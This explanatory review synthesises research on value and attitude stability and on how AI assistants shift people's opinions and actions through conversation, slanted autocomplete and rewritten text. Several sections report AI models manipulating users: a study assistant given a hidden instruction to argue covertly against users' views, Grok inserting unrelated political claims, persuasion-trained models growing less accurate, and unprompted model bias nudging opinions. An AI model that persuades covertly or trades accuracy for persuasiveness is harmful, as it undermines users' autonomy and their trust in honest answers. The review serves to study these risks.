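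Maio and Olson (1998), in *Values as truisms*, proposed that values are like the health beliefs McGuire studied: widely shared, rarely questioned and held with few reasons ready. In the podcast interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Luttrell tries this on himself by saying that he values authenticity, then asking why he does and why anyone else should.

In three experiments, Maio and Olson had people analyse their reasons for holding particular values. This changed how people rated those values, even though nobody had argued against them. If people had already worked out their reasons, listing them should have turned up nothing new and left the ratings unchanged. The ratings did not change when the researchers had given people supporting reasons beforehand, which is what one would expect if a lack of reasons had caused the change.

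*The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003) then tested a direct attack. In the first experiment, some participants prepared a defence of equality by writing either reasons for it or rebuttals to objections, while others prepared nothing. Everyone then received a message arguing against equality, and it persuaded both prepared groups less than the unprepared one. In McGuire's experiments, supporting arguments alone had given weaker protection. Supporting arguments may have worked here because participants had to think of the reasons themselves, or because participants had so few reasons to begin with.

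The second experiment compared writing one's own rebuttals with reading reasons for and against equality. Each gave some protection, and people who did both resisted the message most. Across the two experiments, people who had prepared produced more counterarguments to the attack. Those who produced more counterarguments rated equality as more important afterwards, and higher ratings predicted more favourable attitudes to equality-related policies and practices. The researchers randomised the preparation but not the counterarguing, so the links from counterarguing to importance and attitudes are less certain than the effect of preparation.

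This chain also suggests a way to change attitudes that people would defend if challenged directly. In a 2012 study described in HuffPost's *Creating Attitude Change by Influencing Values*, Kevin Blankenship and colleagues compared arguments against a policy with arguments against the value behind it. Attacking the value changed people's view of the policy more. This may be because people have objections ready when someone criticises a policy they support, but not when someone criticises a general value such as equality.

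Having reasons can also change how people act on a value. In *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior* (Maio, Olson and colleagues, 2001), people who had thought about their reasons for valuing equality later treated members of two arbitrary groups more equally. The example people think of also matters. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) found that people shared points between groups more equally after thinking about a typical case of equality than after thinking about an unusual one, even though the unusual case left the principle itself unchanged.

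An assistant could therefore strengthen or weaken a person's values. If Joan asks why honesty matters, it can give her six good reasons in a few seconds, more than most people could think of, and her commitment may become easier to defend. If she asks it to argue that a small lie to her brother would be kinder, she may have no answer ready.

### Why value priorities change slowly

People's values are fairly stable over years, although all this suggests they should change often. The most widely used account of values comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranged ten basic values in a circle so that neighbouring values serve similar aims and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, achievement is roughly opposite benevolence, which is concern for the people close to you. Researchers ask people to rate the importance of each value, then often subtract each person's average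 rating from their individual ratings to find their priorities. If Joan rates benevolence 5, achievement 4 and the ten values 4 on average, her priorities are +1 for benevolence and 0 for achievement. If she rates everything half a point higher next year, her priorities stay the same.

Bardi and Goodwin explain that psychologists expect values to change less than attitudes because people see their values as central to who they are. Michele Vecchione and colleagues followed a group of young Italian adults for eight years and found that, although some values became more or less important on average, people's rankings relative to one another on each value stayed largely the same. Bardi and colleagues reported in 2009 that when people's values changed, the changes tended to follow Schwartz's circle, with neighbouring values rising together and opposite ones falling.

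Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues produced the same pattern in an experiment in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*. When they changed one set of social values, compatible values became more important to people and conflicting ones less so. So if months of advice about the promotion made ambition more important to Joan, her sense of family duty could weaken without anyone arguing against it.

Large surveys give a more general picture of how adults change. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, asked whether people who change an answer keep the new one or go back to the old one. They used 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which interviewed the same adults three times over four years. Their test predicts the third answer from the first two:

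expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

β measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and α is a constant. The important number is φ (phi), the share of the weight that goes to the more recent of the two answers. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and φ moves towards 1. If people vary around a settled position, both answers predict the third equally well, and φ is 0.5. Converse noticed the same equality in the 1950s and attributed most of it to people with no opinions. Kiley and Vaisey's model also allows for people who have a settled view but report it inconsistently.

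Interviewers asked 2,259 people whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion if she became pregnant as a result of rape, and 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If every change had been temporary or a mistake, about half of those people, 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. Only about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, therefore showed signs of a lasting change, and there was more lasting change on this question than on most.

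About 40% of the questions showed no sign of lasting change. The estimated share of people who changed was below 1% on most of the rest, and no higher than 5% on any of them. All six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, during years when leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Changes also lasted more often when they had outside support, such as from a church congregation or a group of friends at a bar. On a few questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

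Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the analysis with a method that uses all three answers more fully. They analysed each group of respondents separately, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71% of them and the lasting-change model in 16%, with the rest unclear. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home showed lasting change in every group. The gun result is unsurprising, since a gun stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

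These results don't rule out change in adulthood. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) notes that studies using longer panels have found changes in attitudes and values after major life transitions, and uses six such panels to develop an account that allows for both early learning and later change. Four years may be too short to catch many of these transitions. Random errors in the answers also pull φ towards 0.5, which makes lasting change harder to detect. The 2020 method also ignores any shift that moves everyone by the same amount. Most of the 183 questions are about attitudes and behaviour, so they provide little direct evidence about Schwartz's values.

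*Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, which extends this work to 544 questions from ten panels, finds that attitudes are stable on average over the long term but often unstable in the short term. The teacher Zaller and Feldman describe could fit this pattern, holding a steady mix of considerations while giving opposite answers in May and June.

Surveys track values in ordinary life, where most people hear honesty and equality praised and almost never hear a serious argument against them. Persuasion experiments present such arguments and measure their effect. Albarracin and Shavitt put the average effect of a single message or intervention on attitudes at about 0.22 SD. Suppose an argument against a value has a similar effect, three quarters of that effect fades, and a person hears one such argument in four years. The lasting change would then be about 0.05 SD, which a survey would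 struggle to detect. The value would look stable in surveys even though an argument against it could change it.

The General Social Survey panels ended in 2014, years before ChatGPT, so they describe how much adults changed when they met few arguments against their values. An assistant could make people meet such arguments more or less often. It is unlikely to tell Joan that family loyalty doesn't matter, but in the middle of the quarrel she might ask it to make the case that she owes her brother nothing, and ask again the following week. The effects wouldn't simply add up, because answering the arguments as she reads them would also give her practice in defending the value, and by June she might be harder to persuade than she was in February. But she probably won't try to answer them if she is looking for permission to stop visiting.

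## Influence through argument

An argument can change Joan's view of the congestion charge only if she meets it and then finds it convincing. Zaller's 1992 book divides persuasion into these two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, apply them to AI assistants. Across a large group of users,

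average shift = share who receive the argument × average shift among those who receive it.

If an assistant argues against the charge with one user in ten and moves those users by 0.4 SD, the average shift across all users is 0.04 SD. Most experiments measure only the shift among people who have the conversation, because the researchers pay every participant to have it.

### How far one conversation moves people

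In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns, and the researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. Participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The leading models of the time moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points.

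Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by one of the models. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.60 points (52%) with GPT-4.5. These figures imply an effect of about 7 points for a message and about 10 for a conversation.

Other researchers have not found this advantage. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, report that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, had people in Israel either read an AI's paragraphs on five policy questions or discuss the questions with it on a messaging app. People changed 18.4% of their yes-or-no answers after reading and 19.2% after discussing the questions. With only 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a gain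 as large as the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, by Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 266 people either debated a controversial topic with a chatbot or read a statement against their view. Their opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position drifted towards theirs. A model whose position shifts this way is probably less persuasive than one firmly instructed to win. Given the much larger samples in the UK experiments, the advantage of conversation is probably real for models with such instructions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which such models were more persuasive than skilled humans with strong incentives to win, including elite debaters.

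### Why facts matter more than personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the models one of eight strategies. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. In Luttrell's recycling experiment, moral arguments worked on people whose attitudes had a moral basis, but the models given the moral reframing strategy used such arguments on everyone.

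The most persuasive version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. This fits Zaller and Feldman's account, in which people form opinions by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, since a conversation full of claims gives people many new considerations on one side.

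Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested how much a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on facts. In the week before Canada's 2025 election, chatbots argued for either Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and the researchers told some of them to avoid facts and evidence. This cut the overall persuasive effect by more than half, according to Science in Poland. Among people who talked to a pro-Poilievre chatbot, the share who said they would vote for him rose by 7.2 percentage points when it used facts and by 2.5 points when it didn't. But the instruction made no clear difference to the vote for Carney.

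A model's claims can persuade people without being true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the prompts and training methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Information about the listener helped much less. The researchers gave some models the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and trained others on data that also included details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. These profiles contain far less than Joan's assistant might remember after six months of conversations about her job and her brother, so long acquaintance could still produce a larger gain.

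Training had a larger effect. In one experiment, researchers trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies at every turn. This added 2.32 points to the persuasiveness of two open-source models. The smaller one rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The gain was only 0.63 points for models that their developers had already trained heavily. RLHF also uses a reward model, but it predicts people's approval instead of changes in their opinions.

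### Conspiracy theories and election candidates

Arguments from an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories, even though people who hold such beliefs are known for resisting evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered with evidence tailored to them. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and they also became less inclined to believe other conspiracy theories. The researchers suggest that earlier attempts to change such beliefs failed because the evidence was too weak or too general. *Just the facts*, a later experiment with 1,297 people, varied key features of these conversations and still found the effect in most versions. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 SD across nine such trials.

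The same method can also spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that people are not inherently more resistant to an AI that misleads them than to one that informs them. However, debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them.

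Chatbots moved voters less than they moved conspiracy believers. Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. On a 100-point scale of preference between the two, the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3 points, and the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9. The effect in Canada was nearly three times as large. In Massachusetts, chatbots arguing about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points. Most Americans had heard about Trump for years and had probably given the ballot measure little thought, so the larger effect in Massachusetts is roughly what research on attitude strength would predict.

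Some of these effects last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect remained in the US election experiment. The fall in conspiracy beliefs had not faded after two months, according to the researchers' article as quoted by Nieman Lab. These results may differ because a single decisive fact can undermine a belief that something happened, whereas support for a policy or candidate depends on which considerations come to mind when someone asks.

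### Eight weeks of hidden argument

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Velez and colleagues cite this as an example of what people fear from companies that control assistants. They tested whether a subtler version would work by building a general-purpose assistant on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruiting registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it.

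After 3,160 participants had used an assistant for four weeks, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every person. The other 1,738 had the same assistant without the instruction. At the end, 632 of these 1,738 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

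The assistant had a hidden instruction to wait until a conversation touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or poverty, then make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm views on it and many everyday topics lead to it. They paid participants for each week with at least ten conversations.

Even so, the assistant mentioned UBI in only about 3.4% of the hidden-argument group's conversations, and after five weeks just a third of the group had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention.

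The table compares each form of persuasion with its control group, apart from the row on length.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift towards the side argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in an imagined vote on paying $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
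| Typical length of the passages naming UBI | 54 words | 212 words |
| Users felt that it was trying to persuade them | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Users felt that it was biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from about 0 to 0.069 SD. For the imagined vote, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the researchers can't rule out that hidden argument changed no votes.

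Low exposure explains only part of the difference between the two methods. The instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it affected people only through those conversations, the average effect on people who had one was about 0.034 / 0.51, which the researchers put at 0.068 SD. The open conversation had about ten times the overall effect of hidden argument, and about five times the effect hidden argument had on the people it reached. Low exposure therefore roughly halved the effect of hidden argument, and weaker persuasion among the people reached accounts for the rest of the difference.

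The models could persuade people. In a separate test before the trial, one conversation about UBI shifted people's views by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. But a sentence or two of argument in a conversation about household bills gives people much less to think about than several minutes on UBI itself.

Timing also favours the open conversation, because participants answered the questions immediately after it, while some of those who met a hidden argument had done so weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect on those exposed was 0.14 SD. People's own conversations determined who was in this group, so it was not random, but the higher figure suggests that some of the hidden effect had faded. The open effect would probably have faded too. If 40% of it had lasted a month, as in the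 UK experiments, it would have fallen to about 0.14 SD, still four times the overall hidden effect. The researchers planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the first had found so little.

They also checked whether people with more openings for UBI in their earlier conversations moved further. The top third had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third had 0.78, but the two groups showed no difference in effect. This is weak evidence against a benefit from repetition, because even if the effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, too little for the trial to detect reliably.

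People whose assistant used hidden argument were 0.11 SD less willing than the control group to recommend it to a friend and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it, although they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. Arguing more openly would probably have put users off more. The researchers simulated openly persuasive replies to the same messages, and an open-source reward model scored the assistant's real, subtle replies 0.41 SD higher. Training on users' approval might therefore discourage blunt persuasion while having little effect on subtle persuasion.

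Velez and colleagues say their estimate could be too high for a real company's assistant, because people change their minds easily about UBI and because the payments and added economic topics created extra openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a major election. They say the estimate could also be too low, because their instruction was deliberately restrained and a determined company could train a model to persuade or feed it biased sources. Participants had also used the assistant for only four weeks beforehand, and they knew they were in a study and might see persuasive content.

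The trial measures influence on a subject that the assistant has to bring up, but Joan asked about the congestion charge herself, and she raises her quarrel with her brother almost every week. On those subjects she will hear any argument the assistant makes, so how far her views change depends on whether she accepts it.

### Shifts without an instruction to persuade

An assistant can change people's opinions even if nobody has told it to. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model to hold one of these positions or gave it no position, and never told it to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. All 616 participants rated their opinion from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far)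 before and after.

Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that position, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned that one. When it had no assigned position, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". The model also argued better for "not far enough". It offered new evidence in 98% of those conversations, while in the "too far" conversations it changed the subject more often and addressed the stated reasons of only about a quarter of the people who disagreed with it.

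The researchers attribute the shift to a leaning the model acquired in training. It may also have occurred because good arguments that feminism has gone too far are scarcer, or because some people felt that a progressive answer was more acceptable after the conversation. The experiment can't separate these explanations or show how common such shifts are, because it tested only one topic and one model, which has since been retired. It also had everyone discuss feminism, so the 0.37-point shift is an effect on people who receive the argument. The average effect across all users would be much smaller.

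Unintended shifts of this kind matter for drift because they could push many users the same way. If a widely used assistant slightly favours congestion charges, everyone who asks about them gets a similar nudge, and an auditor would find no hidden instruction behind it.

### Warnings of bias

People resist an assistant's arguments more when they think it favours the political party they oppose. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) studied 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial. Participants exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which argued for the economists' view. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version of the warning added a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,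 with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points after the lighter warning and 0.86 after the stronger one, so the warnings reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the stronger one.

The true reduction in persuasion may be larger. The researchers chose people who had just endorsed a mistaken belief, and some would have given a milder answer the second time even without talking to ChatGPT. Every group talked to ChatGPT, so the study had no baseline for this shift. If it accounted for 0.20 points of each fall, the part due to persuasion would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.66 points, or by 34%.

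People who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, much as McGuire's participants defended their beliefs better once they knew that others could attack those beliefs. A warning can therefore protect a user from a slanted assistant, but here it helped people keep mistaken beliefs when the model argued for the experts' position.

### Changing what people do without changing their minds

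Most of these experiments asked people what they thought, but *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also recorded what they did. In two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic.

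The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. They also made people more likely to give money to the organisation. Support for the petition rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second experiment.

The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the effects on attitudes and on signatures was 0.05 across the 15 conditions of the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight strategies of the second. These figures are imprecise because there were so few conditions, and either is compatible with a true correlation of 0.5.

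Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, increasing the share of people who signed by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act increased it by 21.2 points, and combining all the strategies increased it by 23.7. The strategies changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the petition, but increased signing mainly among those who did.

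Signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers paid people to have the conversations, so the results may not extend to larger decisions such as whether to get vaccinated. But the results do show that attitude surveys can miss part of an assistant's influence. If Joan already favoured the congestion charge, a conversation might get her to sign a petition for it without changing her opinion. A survey would then show no drift, even though the conversation had changed what she did.

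## Influence through shared writing and suggested choices

Suppose Joan writes to the council about the congestion charge. She types "I think the charge", and her email assistant suggests "will hit small firms hardest". The assistant is only offering to finish her sentence, not arguing with her. But if she accepts the suggestion, the words go out under her name, and she may come to think of them as her own opinion. In the petition experiments, conversations changed what people did but had little effect on what they thought. The reverse can also happen, when what a person writes or chooses changes what they think.

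### How actions change attitudes

In the 1950s the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students give a short talk defending an assigned position while other students listened. The speakers generally moved further towards the position than the listeners did, an effect psychologists call self-persuasion.

Leon Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they have acted against their own views. In a 1959 experiment he ran with James Carlsmith, students did a dull task and then told the next participant it was fun. Students who got $1 for saying so later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who got $20. The larger payment was a good enough reason for the lie, so those students had less need to change their minds.

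Daryl Bem thought the effect could be explained without discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people with weak or unclear attitudes work out what they think partly by looking at what they have done, much as an onlooker would. Joan might conclude that she opposes the charge because she has just written that she does. Janis favoured "biased scanning", in which defending one side makes people search their memory for reasons on that side, and those reasons then stay easy to recall. This is close to Zaller and Feldman's account of how people answer survey questions, and it suggests that the effect should fade unless the person has thought of reasons that are new to them.

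People may not notice that their attitudes have changed. In 1970, Bem and Keith McConnell found that students who wrote an essay against their own position tended to remember their earlier attitude as matching their new one.

Choosing can change preferences too. In 1956 Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and let them keep one of two. Afterwards they rated the chosen one higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this as proof that choosing changes what people like, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the choice might only have revealed an existing preference. Suppose Joan rates two cars at 6 out of 10 but slightly prefers the electric one. She will probably choose it, and a second, equally rough rating will probably put it ahead, even if her preference never changed.

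To make sure that choices weren't simply revealing existing preferences, Tali Sharot and colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations without seeing which was which. People still rated the destination they had "chosen" higher afterwards, but their ratings did not change when a computer chose for them. In a later experiment with visible choices, Sharot's group found that the effect was still present two and a half to three years later, again only for choices people had made themselves. The choices were hypothetical, so nobody had visited a destination because of the experiment.

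### Defending an answer one never gave

People will even defend choices they did not make. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A patch of glue on the back of the clipboard pulled a slip of paper off the first page, so when participants turned back to explain their answers, two of the statements had the opposite meaning. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted.

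Participants missed just over half of the reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many then argued fluently for the view they had rejected minutes earlier. The researchers call this failure to notice "choice blindness". People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. The survey asked about their moral opinions in general, not about each statement, so this result is consistent with the finding that moral conviction protects attitudes. Participants noticed more of the reversals when their answers had been extreme, but they still missed about a third when their answer had been a 1 or a 9. Part of that advantage may come from the design, since turning a 9 into a 1 is a bigger change than turning a 6 into a 4.

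The same group used a similar trick during Sweden's 2010 election, described in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013). They gave people a questionnaire on 12 issues that divided the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. While each person filled it in, the experimenter secretly prepared a second set of answers that favoured the other side, then stuck it over the original. People corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that put them in the opposing camp. Their voting intentions moved by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 in a control group whose answers the experimenter did not change.

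The researchers conclude that 48% of participants were willing to consider switching coalitions. That figure includes 12% who were undecided before and after, and only 10% went from one side to the other. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tried the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions, as reported in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. People there were less confident in altered answers than in unaltered ones, even when they hadn't noticed the alteration, so some trace of the original view seems to survive.

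Some of the changes outlast the experiment. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports lasting shifts in two experiments. *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* describes an experiment in which political views were still different about a week later, most clearly among people who were allowed to explain the altered answers in their own words. This would be expected if people persuade themselves by making up reasons.

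An assistant that remembers past conversations can put someone in this position without sleight of hand. In June, it may tell Joan that she supported the charge in March, when she had only asked about it. She might correct the mistake, or she might explain why she supported the charge.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to show that a writing assistant with a slant can change what its users think about a public issue. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. A suggestion appeared whenever the writer paused, and pressing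 the tab key accepted it one word at a time.

People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as a control group who wrote alone, and the critical assistant made people about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. In a survey afterwards about their own opinions, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Opinions shifted by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one.

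People wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and took only 11.5% entirely from the assistant, so most were not just accepting suggestions to finish sooner. Those who spent four to six minutes on the task still wrote differently from the control group, though the difference was smaller than for those who rushed. Few people noticed the slant. Only 30% of those whose assistant's suggestions went against their views said the suggestions were not balanced, and only 10% did when the suggestions matched their views.

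A weakness of the experiment is that the researchers did not ask for opinions beforehand, because asking might have committed people to a position. They asked afterwards what people used to think, but the assistant had shifted those answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Bem and McConnell's students misremembered their earlier opinions in the same way. Random assignment still makes the comparison between groups sound, but it is impossible to tell which individuals changed their minds.

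A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, fixed this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. Some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and others read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before they began. In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, votes for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the slanted suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's side, but the control group did not.

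In the first experiment, opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as they did after one open conversation about basic income in the trial by Velez and colleagues. If opinions on testing vary about as much as opinions on basic income, the unrequested suggestions had roughly the same effect as a chatbot that argued openly.

The suggestions also shifted opinions more than the fixed list did, so the information in them can't be the whole explanation. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggested words. This group was self-selected, but in the earlier experiment the people who turned suggestions down were mainly those who disagreed with the assistant, so selection would probably hide a shift towards the assistant rather than create one.

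About three quarters of participants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people about the bias before they wrote made no difference, nor did telling them afterwards. Warnings did weaken the chatbot's influence in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Perhaps a warning helps only when people have an opponent to argue with, which they don't when they are finishing their own sentence.

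Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not separate cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as explanations for the shift in opinions. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after the writing, so nobody knows whether the shift lasts or grows with repeated use.

### What happens while people write

To study how suggestions have this effect, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant, then played each session back and asked what the person had been thinking. People usually began by recalling something from their own lives. When a suggestion appeared, they stopped to judge it. One participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

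Most people accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, or if it didn't contradict what they meant to say. They then added examples from their own experience, which made the idea feel like theirs. One man had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted several critical suggestions because, he said, "they weren't wrong". Others rejected a suggestion and then wrote a reply to it, so it still determined what they wrote about. Almost everyone felt in control because they could refuse or edit any sentence, even though they didn't choose which ideas the assistant suggested.

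The researchers also reanalysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded, which adds detail to the 2023 result but does not replicate it. People with an assistant took nearly a third of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner. They had a suggestion on the screen for nearly two minutes of a four-minute task. Those with the favourable assistant wrote more about global connections, and those with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, even in the words they typed themselves.

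That link could partly run the other way, because the assistant continues whatever the person has begun to write. But participants were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the suggestions caused the difference in topics between the two groups. This difference also fits biased scanning better than simple copying, because a person who has spent four minutes thinking of examples of online bullying will have them in mind when answering survey questions about social media.

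Mor Naaman, who worked on all of these studies, told Science News that he now asks an AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts. The interviews suggest a reason this might work, though none of the experiments tested it.

### When only the expressed opinion changes

An assistant can also change what people appear to think without changing their private opinions. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs on political proposals. ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek then wrote another version from the person's rating, notes or full paragraph, and the person could edit it until it reflected their view. Other people read both versions without knowing an AI was involved.

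On 100-point scales, readers thought the writers sounded 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident in the AI versions. Most writers said they would not want an AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet the writers edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and in 63% of cases they preferred the AI version to their own. About half of those who preferred it said it reflected their opinion better. Telling a new group of writers about the distortions did not change how often they edited or which version they preferred.

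The researchers then trained a model to pick the version closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the added extremity by about half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 58.9% to 48.8%. People seem to like sounding confident, and readers tend to associate confidence with extremity. A developer who trains an assistant on users' approval would therefore have little reason to remove the distortion.

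Other experiments found text becoming more neutral. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Among those who had the model write much of their text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. Access was random, but participants chose how much to use the model, so people with no firm view may have been more likely to let it write for them. The model also had less information about writers' views than in the UK experiment, where writers told it which side they were on. Heavy users said that the essays sounded less like them, but they were as satisfied as everyone else.

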